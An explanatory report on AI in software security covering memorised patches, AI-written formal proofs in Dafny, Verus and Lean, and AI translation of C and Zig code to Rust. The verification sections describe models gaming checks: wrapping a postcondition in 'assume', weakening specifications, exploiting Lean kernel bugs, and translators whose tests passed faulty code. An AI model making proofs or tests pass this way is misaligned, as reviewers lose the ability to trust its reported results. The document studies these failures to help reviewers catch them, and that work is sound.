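Shen and colleagues looked for memorised patches more directly by measuring how closely AI patches resembled the developers' own on an older benchmark, SEC-bench. Near-matches made up 22% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 24% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A near-match doesn't prove that the model had memorised the fix, because some flaws have one obvious repair. The share was only 8% to 13% when the same models were given just the code around the flaw. Access to the whole project may help a model reproduce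 a memorised patch, or may help it work out the right one.

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code. Patches that nearly matched the published fixes almost disappeared. Maintainers mostly need patches for new vulnerabilities, which have no published fix that a model could have memorized, so success rates on famous old CVEs may overstate how well a model would patch new ones.

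### Human patches fail too

Some official fixes in the P2Patch study were also incomplete. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, at least one exploit worked both before and after the official fix. The sample wasn't random, so 40% isn't a general failure rate for human patches.

Iranmanesh and colleagues then traced what happened to 23 of these gaps. The projects had later closed 14, after a median of just over two years. The other nine were still open in August 2026, one and a half to ten years after the original fix, and the team reported them to the projects. Some may be harmless because attackers can't reach the affected function.

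Large, well-known projects also release incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in the Python projects PyYAML, Pillow and Django. For example, PyYAML's developers fixed a flaw in 2020, but the fix missed something that still let an attacker run code, and a second CVE followed.

On the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fixes had gaps, Claude Code's single attempt blocked an average of 42.1% of the exploits those fixes missed, and P2Patch blocked 62.5%. The team chose these exploits because the official fix fails against them, and the other 324 because the official fix stops them. The developers' scores were therefore fixed in advance at 0% on one set and 100% on the other, so the results don't show that the AI wrote better patches. They do show that people and AI systems leave different gaps, so a maintainer who has both patches can learn something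 by running each side's exploits against the other's patch.

### When the attacker finds no bypass

P2Patch's exploiter found no bypass in 58 of the 99 runs in which it attacked a patch. The value of that result depends on how capable the exploiter was and how thoroughly it searched. P2Patch ends the search as soon as the exploiter produces no new exploit or produces one that fails, so "no bypass found" may rest on a single unsuccessful attempt.

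One of the 58 patches was for Hutool, a Java library with a flaw similar to the one in plexus-utils. The patch blocked the first exploit and the exploiter found no way around it, but four of the five hidden exploits still worked. Claude Code's single attempt, made without any exploit, blocked four of the five. The team says the first exploit led the patcher to repair one path and leave the others.

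A patch can still be incomplete after the patcher blocks every bypass the exploiter finds. For a flaw in Apache CXF, a Java framework for web services, the patcher blocked all four bypasses the exploiter found, but one of the two hidden exploits still worked.

As with a bug finder, a maintainer can measure the attacker's recall, here by giving it patches with known gaps. Private examples are best because a model may remember public ones, such as the 2016 fix in plexus-utils.

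## Checking an AI-written proof that code is free of a flaw

A *formal proof* is an argument written in a language so strict that a program can check every step. Because it covers all inputs, it can show that a patch closes a vulnerability, which a series of failed attacks cannot do. This works only if somebody has stated exactly what the patched code must never do.

As with a PoC, the recipient can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. A proof found after fifty failed attempts is as good as one found on the first. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides for every program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, but it doesn't rule out proofs that particular programs are free of a flaw.

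Checking can also be far easier than proving. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has announced a machine-checked proof of the theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Nobody will read all of it, but the theorem fits on one line. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses the same theorem to argue that a person only has to check that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by it, since the machine checks the rest.

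### Proving that a buffer copy stays in bounds

A verified program has four parts: the specification, the code, the proof and the checker. This small function copies `n` bytes from one array to another. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Copy(src: array<bv8>, dst: array<bv8>, n: nat)
  requires n <= src.Length && n <= dst.Length
  modifies dst
{
  var i := 0;
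  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    dst[i] := src[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The specification begins with the `requires` line, a *precondition* that callers must meet: both arrays have room for `n` bytes. The `modifies` line lets the function change `dst` and nothing else. Dafny adds a rule of its own, that every read or write must fall inside the array. The code is the loop. The proof is the `invariant` line, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. The argument has three steps:

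- At the start `i` is 0 and `n` isn't negative, so `i` is at most `n`.
- The loop body runs only if `i` is less than `n`. Since `n` is at most the length of each array, position `i` exists in both.
- The body then adds 1 to `i`. Because `i` was less than `n`, it is still at most `n`, and the invariant holds for the next pass.

These steps work for arrays of any length and any content. If an AI had written `while i <= n`, the last pass would write to position `n`, which doesn't exist when `dst` holds exactly `n` bytes, so Dafny would reject the program.

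The checker in this case is Dafny together with a solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. Verus, a verifier for Rust, works similarly. According to *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026), it translates the code, the specification and the proof hints into formulas and passes them to a solver called Z3. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, instead builds a complete proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step. Lean's users mainly have to trust the kernel, while users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the translation and the solver.

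### What the proof of the copy leaves out

If someone deletes the whole loop, Dafny still accepts the function, because a function that never writes anything never writes out of bounds. To require actual copying, the specification needs a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true when the function ends:

```
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> dst[k] == src[k]
```

The empty version now fails, and the original needs a second invariant stating that the bytes copied so far match. The new specification still lets the function overwrite whatever `dst` holds beyond the first `n` bytes, so someone has to notice this and add a line forbidding it.

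The theorem applies only to calls that meet its precondition. If an unverified program calls this function with a value of `n` taken from an attacker's message, `n` may exceed the length of the array, and the theorem then doesn't cover the call.

Some security properties don't appear in such a specification. For example, a function that compares a submitted password with the stored one might be required to return "true" exactly when they match. It can meet that requirement and still stop at the first wrong character, which lets an attacker work out from its running time how many characters were right. The theorem about the copy also doesn't cover who may see the data. The copying function could put one customer's records into another customer's web page without leaving the bounds of an array. Specifications can cover timing and access rights, but only if their writers include them and the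 mathematical model of the program represents them.

### What AI can prove, and what it costs

Verified software has been rare because proving a program correct takes people far more work than writing it. Language models are now reducing that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof. For most tasks, the models had five attempts, and they received the checker's error messages after each failure.

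| Language | Best single model | Solved by that model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The success rates in the paper's summary come from the last column, so someone who uses a single model should expect lower rates. Most tasks were also small, with solutions under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean had the lowest success rate because models have mostly learned to use it to prove mathematics rather than properties of code.

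Models improved quickly on an older Dafny test in which they are given the code and write only the proof. The best model proved 68% of the programs in June 2024 and 89% about a year later. The paper's 96% figure again counts a program as solved if any model proved it.

Proofs about real systems are longer and depend on more definitions. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) built *VeruSAGE-Bench* from 849 functions in eight Rust projects that experts had verified with Verus. The projects include operating systems, a storage system and a memory allocator. The researchers kept the code and specifications, removed the proofs and asked AI agents to write new ones.

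| Model, in a general coding agent | Functions proved | Average time | Average cost per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3 minutes | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 minutes | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9 minutes | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7 minutes | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15 minutes | $13.70 |

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the 94%. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the functions in Atmosphere, one of the operating systems, which was not public when Anthropic trained the model. In an operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

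The agents depended heavily on the checker. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on its first attempt for only 3% of the functions. It often guessed which intermediate facts would help and used Verus to check the guesses. Its successful proofs had a median length of 24 lines, compared with nine for the experts' proofs of the same functions. The longer proofs are tedious to read, but Verus can check them without anyone reading them.

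The 94% depends on human help. For 460 of the functions, the experts had split the proof into *lemmas*, smaller theorems that lead up to the main one, and the agents could see the statements of these lemmas. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those functions fell from 92% to 87%, and the average cost rose to $52. The hardest project was Anvil's controller for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. Without lemmas, the model proved only 41% of the functions there, at $96 per function attempted, or about $234 per completed proof. One failed attempt cost more than $500. A team may have to pay again whenever it edits the function.

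Many of the hard proofs needed an invariant stronger than the property the experts wanted. Even if a property holds at every step of a program, assuming it at one step may not be enough to prove it at the next, so the prover has to find a stronger property that is enough. Yang and colleagues think that proving more than the task requires is counterintuitive for a model.

Later work has applied such tools inside whole projects, where an agent must also find the definitions it needs. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51% success rate on tests of this kind. It also proved 23 previously unverified functions in CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas operating system. People supplied the specifications for both results. Yang and colleagues had no evidence that models could divide the goals of a whole system into sound specifications for each function.

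### When the proof is right and the theorem is wrong

A success rate for proofs measures how often the checker accepted a proof, even if the specification was wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful results for each combination of language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the model proved something other than what the original problem asked for. They don't count this as cheating, because the models correctly solved the problems they were given.

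Letting an AI write the specification as well adds another risk, because the specification may be wrong. In one task from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program must pair up numbers so that the two in each pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that ruled out only pairs in which both numbers were even. It allowed the pair (3, 6), although 3 divides both numbers, so a verifier could certify a program that gives wrong answers.

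Specifications can also repeat the code's mistakes. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on faulty programs, each with a plain-language statement of what the program should do. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject such a program. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was well formed and consistent with the requirement. Less commonly, the verifier accepted a faulty program, and in those cases the specification had more often repeated the program's error than been too loose. Repeating the error is the worse failure for a security review, because a specification written from vulnerable code may describe the vulnerability as intended behaviour.

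A model can also make a proof pass by assuming or removing what it was supposed to prove. Verus has commands that make it accept a statement without proof, which developers use while a proof is unfinished. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) shows a model misusing one on a function that had to report whether every number in a list was below a threshold. The model put the whole postcondition inside an `assume` statement at the end, and Verus marked it as proved. Software can catch this by comparing the commands in the model's output with those in the input. Bursuc and colleagues also prevented models from editing the specification, since replacing a postcondition with `ensures true` makes any proof trivial.

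Simple checks like these don't establish that a specification is meaningful. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which draws on an in-house system that generates verified Dafny code, points out that a check for whether the code refers to the official specification can fail a program that states sound conditions of its own. The same check can pass a program whose official specification is true of every program.

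Tests can expose many weak specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that allowed results below −1, which the correct one excludes. Dafny accepted the program but couldn't prove the test cases from that postcondition. A tester can check the copy function's specification the same way, by adding code that copies the bytes 1, 2, 3 and a claim that `dst[0]` is then 1. Dafny can't prove this claim from the first specification, because it checks a call using only the function's specification, not its code. The tester can also add a false claim, which Dafny should reject.

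### Where verified software has failed

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that parts of it preserve the meaning of the programs it translates. In 2011, researchers tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

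That essay reports a similar experiment on AI-written proofs. In lean-zip, ten AI agents had written a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it without human help. One of the main theorems concerns any data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

In the essay's test, a Claude agent attacked the code after the theorems and documentation had been removed so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling more than 105 million executions, and also used sanitizers and hand-written malicious files. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

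The first flaw was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and none of lean-zip's theorems covered that code. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The second was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. In 64-bit arithmetic, sums wrap around to zero at 2<sup>64</sup>, so if *n* is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read far more data than that into them. An archive with that number in its size field triggered the overflow. Lean (2026) fixed it in a release on 14 April.

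| Software | Verified part | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | No bugs found in the optimisation steps | The unverified front end |
| lean-zip, crash | No memory errors found | The archive reader, which had no theorems |
| lean-zip, overflow | No memory errors found | Lean's runtime, part of the trusted base |

The lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is impressive, but its theorems may not be the only reason for it. Lean's type system rules out many memory errors in any program, proved or not. The theorem above is also weaker than it may seem. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, just as an empty function satisfied the first specification of the copy. And it applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker can send a file built in any other way. The project has further theorems about the compression format, but this one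 alone gives no guarantee against malicious files.

### When the checker accepts a false proof

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. He had made it with the help of AI, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes how the same bug could yield a proof that 0 = 1. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, the bug could also have yielded a "proof" that a program was safe.

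Nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, had also accepted Kumar's proof. Brossard takes this as evidence that rechecking with an independent program wasn't enough. Lean's more precise account is that nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, and that Kumar's proof exploited both. A second checker would probably catch an accidental error, since the same mistake is unlikely to trigger separate bugs in two programs, but someone trying to deceive can look for a bug in each.

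More bugs followed in August. Lean's developers list one that a researcher at OpenAI reported using the company's internal models, after which an OpenAI agent built two exploits. Nanoda rejected both. Another bug affected nanoda as well, though Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, would have rejected the false proof. A further bug let a counter in Lean's runtime overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. This caused a use-after-free in the kernel that an attacker could use to prove a false statement, such as that a program with memory errors has none.

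Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which discusses the Collatz episode, notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, and in many others.

These bugs weaken the claim that nobody has to trust the AI. A model will rarely hit a flaw in the kernel through an ordinary mistake, but it may find one if it tries thousands of times to get a proof accepted, and modern models are good at finding bugs. Brossard quotes Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." Lean's guide to validating proofs calls code that tries to trick the system "malicious" and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

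The known cases were all demonstrations, and none involved a false proof about software that people relied on. The developers also fixed the bugs quickly. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says they pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after the report. Users can then run the corrected checker on their old proofs, and any proof that depended on the bug should fail. People disagree about how long a false proof could go unnoticed. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a wager on whether one will survive scrutiny by both people and AI within a year.

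### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer who receives an AI-written proof can skip most of the proof itself. The work is in these five steps:

1. Read the theorem, along with every definition it uses. Ask whether an empty function, or one with a known vulnerability, would satisfy it. If an older version of the specification exists, compare the two. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) did this for proofs about C programs, with at least two people independently judging whether the AI had changed the code or weakened its conditions.
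2. Look for steps that the AI assumed or skipped. In Verus, these include `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`. In Lean, an unfinished step is marked `sorry`, and the command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem takes for granted. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any others need an explanation.
3. Recheck the proof in a clean environment. Lean's tool for this is called comparator. The reviewer writes the theorem in a separate file, and comparator builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't interfere with the checking. Outside the sandbox, it runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the reviewer chooses, nanoda. It also confirms that the AI proved the reviewer's theorem and not a similar one. Both checkers should be the latest versions.
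4. List the trusted base. For a compiled Lean program this includes the kernel, the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the processor. For Dafny or Verus it also includes the solver.
5. Find the unverified code around the verified part, and review and test it like any other code. Places where outside data enters deserve the most attention, as lean-zip's archive reader shows. So do calls into the verified part, because the caller has to meet its preconditions.

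The second step would have exposed one false proof. Trail of Bits found that, for an enormous position, Lean's definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty slice while the compiled version returned the whole text. The company used that contradiction to derive a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a valid proof. The proof relied on the result of compiled code, not on a bug in the kernel. Lean records that reliance as an additional axiom, and `#print axioms` listed it. The command listed no additional axioms for Kumar's disproof, so only the third step could have caught it, and only with an up-to-date checker.

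### What a proof shows about the real world

In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot raise a more basic objection. They distinguish deductive statements, which follow with certainty from assumptions, from claims about the world, which rest on observation and may turn out to be wrong. Euclid's theorems follow from his axioms, but we have to measure physical space to find out whether it obeys those axioms. Similarly, a proof about a program concerns a mathematical model of that program, and no theorem within the model can establish that a real computer behaves as the model describes.

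They argue that a model's assumptions need testing even when they are reasonable. Assuming no air resistance works for a falling brick but not for a feather, and only a test can tell the two cases apart. The overflow in Lean's runtime involved a similarly reasonable assumption, that requesting an array of *n* bytes yields room for *n* bytes, which is true for almost every *n* but not all.

They also doubt that the mathematical view of programs suits much of today's software. One can completely describe the inputs of a sorting algorithm, but a networked application depends on other machines and on people, some of them hostile. A model of it may leave out what an attacker exploits.

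Supporters of verification can accept all of this and still reply that a proof reduces what people have to review. A reviewer of the copy function can read a short specification and check whether the callers, the compiler and the machine behave as assumed, instead of considering every way the loop might go wrong. Many programs share the same compiler and runtime, so a repair there helps all of them. For example, the fix that followed the attack on lean-zip protects every Lean program that reads files in this way.

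How much reading a proof saves depends on the length of the specification. The functions in VeruSAGE-Bench came with an average of 498 lines of specification, while the experts' proofs averaged 54 lines. For Anvil's controller, the specifications averaged 2,037 lines. These numbers overstate how much a person must read, because they include conditions on helper functions that Verus checks elsewhere, and many functions share the same definitions. Even so, they contrast sharply with Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a very long proof. A person may be able to read the whole statement for a library with a simple purpose in a few minutes, but understanding the statement for an operating system may be a substantial audit in itself.

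The two positions conflict less than they may seem to. Herley and van Oorschot accept that deduction can show what follows from assumptions about the world, as it does in physics, as long as people test the predictions. For verified software, that means running the compiled program and attacking it at the points where the proof relies on assumptions. The experiment on lean-zip did this and exposed a false assumption within a day.

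## Removing a class of flaws by translating code to a memory-safe language

Every verified program needs its own specification, but memory safety is the same requirement for all programs. A compiler can therefore enforce it on each build without anyone writing a specification or a proof. C compilers don't do this, but the compiler for Rust, a language about as fast as C, does. If AI can translate old C programs into Rust, their users get a guarantee that a whole class of flaws is absent, which no number of clean scans could provide. Somebody still has to check that each new program does what the old one did.

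### How Rust rules out memory errors

In Rust, each value has one *owner*, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory automatically, so a programmer can't free it twice. Other code can *borrow* the value through a reference, but the reference must not outlive the value. At any moment, a value can have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

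The compiler rejects this program for breaking the last rule:

```
let mut sizes = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &sizes[0];
sizes.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

`first` is a reference to the first number in a list. If adding a fourth number requires more room, the program moves the list elsewhere and frees the old memory. `first` would then point to freed memory, and printing it would be a use-after-free. A C compiler accepts the equivalent program, which works as long as the list doesn't move. Rust's compiler rejects the Rust version even if the list has room to spare, because `push` changes the list while `first` still borrows from it.

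Out-of-bounds access needs a different method, since a position in an array often comes from the program's input and the compiler can't know it. Rust keeps the length with the array and checks each position against that length when the program runs. If the position is too large, the program *panics*, which usually stops it. A version of FFmpeg's video decoder in safe Rust might still have stopped on the frame with 65,536 slices, but it couldn't have written outside its memory. Stopping can still do harm. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) links an outage at the internet company Cloudflare to a Rust program that panicked because a value was missing.

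The guarantee has three exceptions. Programmers can mark code as `unsafe`, which lets it follow pointers that the compiler hasn't checked. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses. Rust programs can also call C libraries, and the compiler can't check what those do. Finally, the guarantee depends on the compiler, which has bugs. For years it accepted certain contrived programs that used freed memory without containing any `unsafe` code.

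### Translating by rule, by AI or both

C2Rust, a widely used converter, translates C to Rust line by line using fixed rules. Wallach shows its output for a three-line C program that greets the user by name. The translation has more than 30 lines, most of them handling C-style pointers in `unsafe` code, and it still crashes if the user gives no name. A version written by a person takes five lines of safe Rust and prints an empty name instead of crashing. C2Rust's version preserves the original behaviour better but adds almost no safety.

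An AI translator can restructure a program as a person would, but it can also change what the program does. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) therefore let an AI agent translate the program and then test the result against the original C. Their system, ACTOR, can use several commercial coding agents, including Amazon's Kiro. They compared it with other translators on 338 test cases from TRACTOR, a DARPA programme that aims to automate C-to-Rust translation.

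128 of the 338 cases are different configurations of a single program, SPHINCS+, which produces digital signatures. C2Rust failed all 128 because two files declare the same function in conflicting ways. Leaving SPHINCS+ out changes the ranking:

| Translator | Method | Passed, of 338 | Passed without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Code that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | AI agent | 325 | 197 | 50% |
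| ACTOR with Claude Code | AI agent | 319 | 203 | 53% |
| C2Rust | Fixed rules | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust | C2Rust, then AI rewriting | 154 | 154 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | One request to a model | 154 | 154 | 10% |
| SmartC2Rust | AI, one segment at a time | 40 | 40 | 2% |

C2Rust is thus at least as reliable as ACTOR on everything except SPHINCS+, though its output is less safe. C2SaferRust's output passed fewer tests than the C2Rust code it started from, partly because C2SaferRust changed how other programs call the library. Even ACTOR's code is half unsafe, mainly because most of the cases are libraries that existing C programs must be able to call. On another test set without that requirement, only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

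Six teams have worked on TRACTOR since June 2025. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one of their methods, in which conventional program analysis guides an AI through many small rewriting steps and a companion tool checks the result. The programme's report on its first 150 test programs gives only combined results, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't see which team failed on which program.

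In a later trial, DARPA's staff chose libgit2, a real library for the version-control system Git, and ran six specialised translators on it. According to Schesch and Ernst, the staff reported that only ACTOR came close to a correct translation. This is the account of ACTOR's own developers, but it also means that the other five translators didn't come close on a real library.

### What "behaves the same" means

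A translation R of a C program C behaves the same if R(x) = C(x) for every input x. Matching results on some inputs can't prove this. Syzygy, another AI system, translated the Zopfli compression program, and its developers reported that the translation passed tests on a million random inputs of 10 to 10 million characters. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) reports that, given an empty input, the C version wrote a final block and the Rust version wrote nothing.

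Hassnain surveyed 34 AI-based translators and retested all 11 whose developers had released both the C and the Rust code in a form he could run. He found faulty translations from all 11, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The developers' checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the C and Rust programs on an input that revealed the difference.

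ACTOR's translations were among them. Hassnain tested 149 translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed TRACTOR's hidden tests. More than half of those 26 differed only in how they read numbers, for example by rejecting a number with a space in front of it, which C accepts. Some of the 11 systems date from 2024, and newer models may do better. But the true number of defects is probably higher, because his tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted in correct translations, depending on the system.

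The claim also needs an exception for inputs on which the translation *should* behave differently. When a C program writes past the end of an array, its behaviour is *undefined*, meaning that the C standard allows any result. Hassnain counts a difference only if he finds no undefined behaviour in the C program on that input. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, by Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), takes the compiled C program as the reference even where the standard leaves its behaviour undefined, but the automatic scoring skips tests known to involve such behaviour. In such cases, they consider it worst for a translation to silently change what the program does, and they leave open which of the other options is best.

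An example from Wallach's talk shows how awkward this exception can be. A C program copies the user's password into an eight-byte buffer and compares it with the correct one, `s3cr8tpw`. A long enough input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. Even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, because it has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to the end of any text. That overflow is undefined behaviour, so a comparison of the program with its translation that skipped all undefined behaviour would skip every successful login.

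Google's Gemini translated this program into safe Rust, which removed the overflow. The password is still in the program, where anyone who can read the file may find it. Rust's compiler allows this, and a faithful translation would keep it. ACTOR's instructions for libraries tell the agent to reproduce bugs in the C code exactly rather than fix them. This makes the two versions easier to compare, but it also carries over every faulty permission check.

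An agent may copy such flaws even without that instruction. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. The share of secure solutions was about 35 percentage points lower on average when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. The study didn't cover translation, where an agent has even more reason to follow the existing code. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so a security review after translation is worthwhile.

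### How to judge a finished translation

The reviewer starts with the unsafe code, because the compiler's guarantee depends on it. Counting the lines inside `unsafe` blocks gives a rough idea, but one block may contain a single risky operation or fifty. Okhravi and colleagues count the operations that require `unsafe`. That count doesn't show whether an operation was necessary, so somebody has to read the code. One TRACTOR team produced a safe version of a function along with an unsafe wrapper for C programs to call. The wrapper performed the whole computation itself instead of calling the safe version.

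Next, the reviewer runs the original project's tests and checks that they actually ran. One system that Hassnain examined, SACTOR, accepted a poker program in which a function returned "true" for every card. The program's test printed that it had failed but reported success to the operating system, and SACTOR checked only that report. Another system replaced a library's tests with 14 of its own. In the translation, one function ignored its length argument, so a request to append one letter of "hello" appended the whole word. None of the 14 tests called that function, but the project's original test for it would have caught the mistake.

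The reviewer then gives both programs the same generated inputs, including ones the translator never used, and treats the old program's behavior as correct. The comparison has to cover everything users can observe, such as output, exit codes and files. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file it produced, and the ordinary bzip2 refused to open them. RustMap's check had passed the files because it first ran them through a recovery tool. Planting bugs in the translation, as Hassnain did, shows how many differences the comparison would miss.

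Interfaces need a separate review because a C program that calls the new library can still pass it a bad pointer or the wrong length. The translation may also lose distinctions that callers rely on. For example, libcsv, which reads tables stored as text, has an option to report an empty field differently from an empty pair of quotation marks, but an AI translation reported both the same way.

Finally, the project has to plan for changes to the original. If developers keep working on the C version, someone has to port every security fix to the Rust version and compare the two again. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years because the original keeps gaining features. A translation that takes days largely avoids this problem, provided the project then switches to it.

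### Bun's port from Zig

Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, switched from Zig to Rust, a memory-safe language, in May 2026. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer, and Bun's developers kept having to fix use-after-free errors and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models, so the account is also an advertisement for Anthropic.

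Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two others reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. In one case, Claude's Rust code passed a C library some memory to close later, then immediately freed that memory. The compiler accepted this because it can't determine what a C library will do with a pointer, but a reviewing copy noticed the use-after-free.

Sumner merged the port after it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. But by July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, an `assert` in Zig always runs the code inside it. Claude translated one as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds, so a step that updated a list of files ran in the developers' test builds but not in the release users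 had.

Another of the 19 came from a bug in the Zig code that the translation preserved. The bug could make Bun write one place past the end of a list, but only after it had stored millions of long filenames. The port accidentally made the list much smaller, and real projects began to reach the end. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past it, because the developers had switched off bounds checks there for speed. In the Rust version, a bounds check made the program panic, so the bug caused a crash instead of a possible vulnerability.

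About 4% of the new code is unsafe, which amounts to some 27,000 lines and 13,000 uses of the word `unsafe`. Much of it is single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. Spending five minutes reviewing each use would take one person about half a year. Bun also still relies on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine, and the port did nothing to make those safe. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of AI security review, and fuzzing has led to about 15 further changes.

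Some outside evidence suggests that the port works in practice. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the version number of the then-unreleased Rust edition in his own copy of Claude Code.

### The curl rewrites

Two AI-made versions of curl in Rust appeared in 2026, neither from curl's own developers. The second, published in November, reportedly cost $8,600. By Stenberg's count, the translation turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust.

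Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines of old code, or $1,000 per line. Bun's port cost about 31 cents per original line, and the curl rewrite cost less than 5 cents. These two prices cover computing but not people's time, and leave out most of the work of judging the result. They can't be compared directly with the estimate, but they suggest that writing the new code is no longer the main expense.

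Stenberg replies that writing the code was never the hard part. The AI had learned from curl's source code for years and had excellent documentation and thousands of tests to work from. The translation took the agents a little over three weeks, and in that time curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including over 200 bug fixes and a few fixes for vulnerabilities. The Rust version has none of these changes unless somebody transfers them. He acknowledges that its author could convert the roughly 11 new changes a day as they arrive, but he wonders whether anyone will keep that up.

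### How much memory safety would gain

Stenberg judged that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 (17.3%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by November. The other 67 would have been just as possible in Rust. Wallach puts the share at roughly 70% for software such as Chrome and Windows.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the severity of the vulnerabilities counted. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) of Intel put the share at up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities, whereas most of curl's 81 vulnerabilities were minor. Safe Rust would have prevented the only high-severity one, the HTTP/2 upload flaw. One flaw is too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, but 17.3% probably understates how much of the danger in curl comes from memory errors.

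The programs also differ. A browser runs untrusted scripts that can create and destroy objects in any order an attacker chooses, which gives the attacker many chances to cause a use-after-free. curl mostly moves data, and many of its flaws are logic errors, such as reusing a connection that belongs to another user. Years of testing with fuzzers and sanitizers have probably also removed many of curl's memory errors but not its logic errors. This testing explains less than the other differences do, because browser developers test in the same way.

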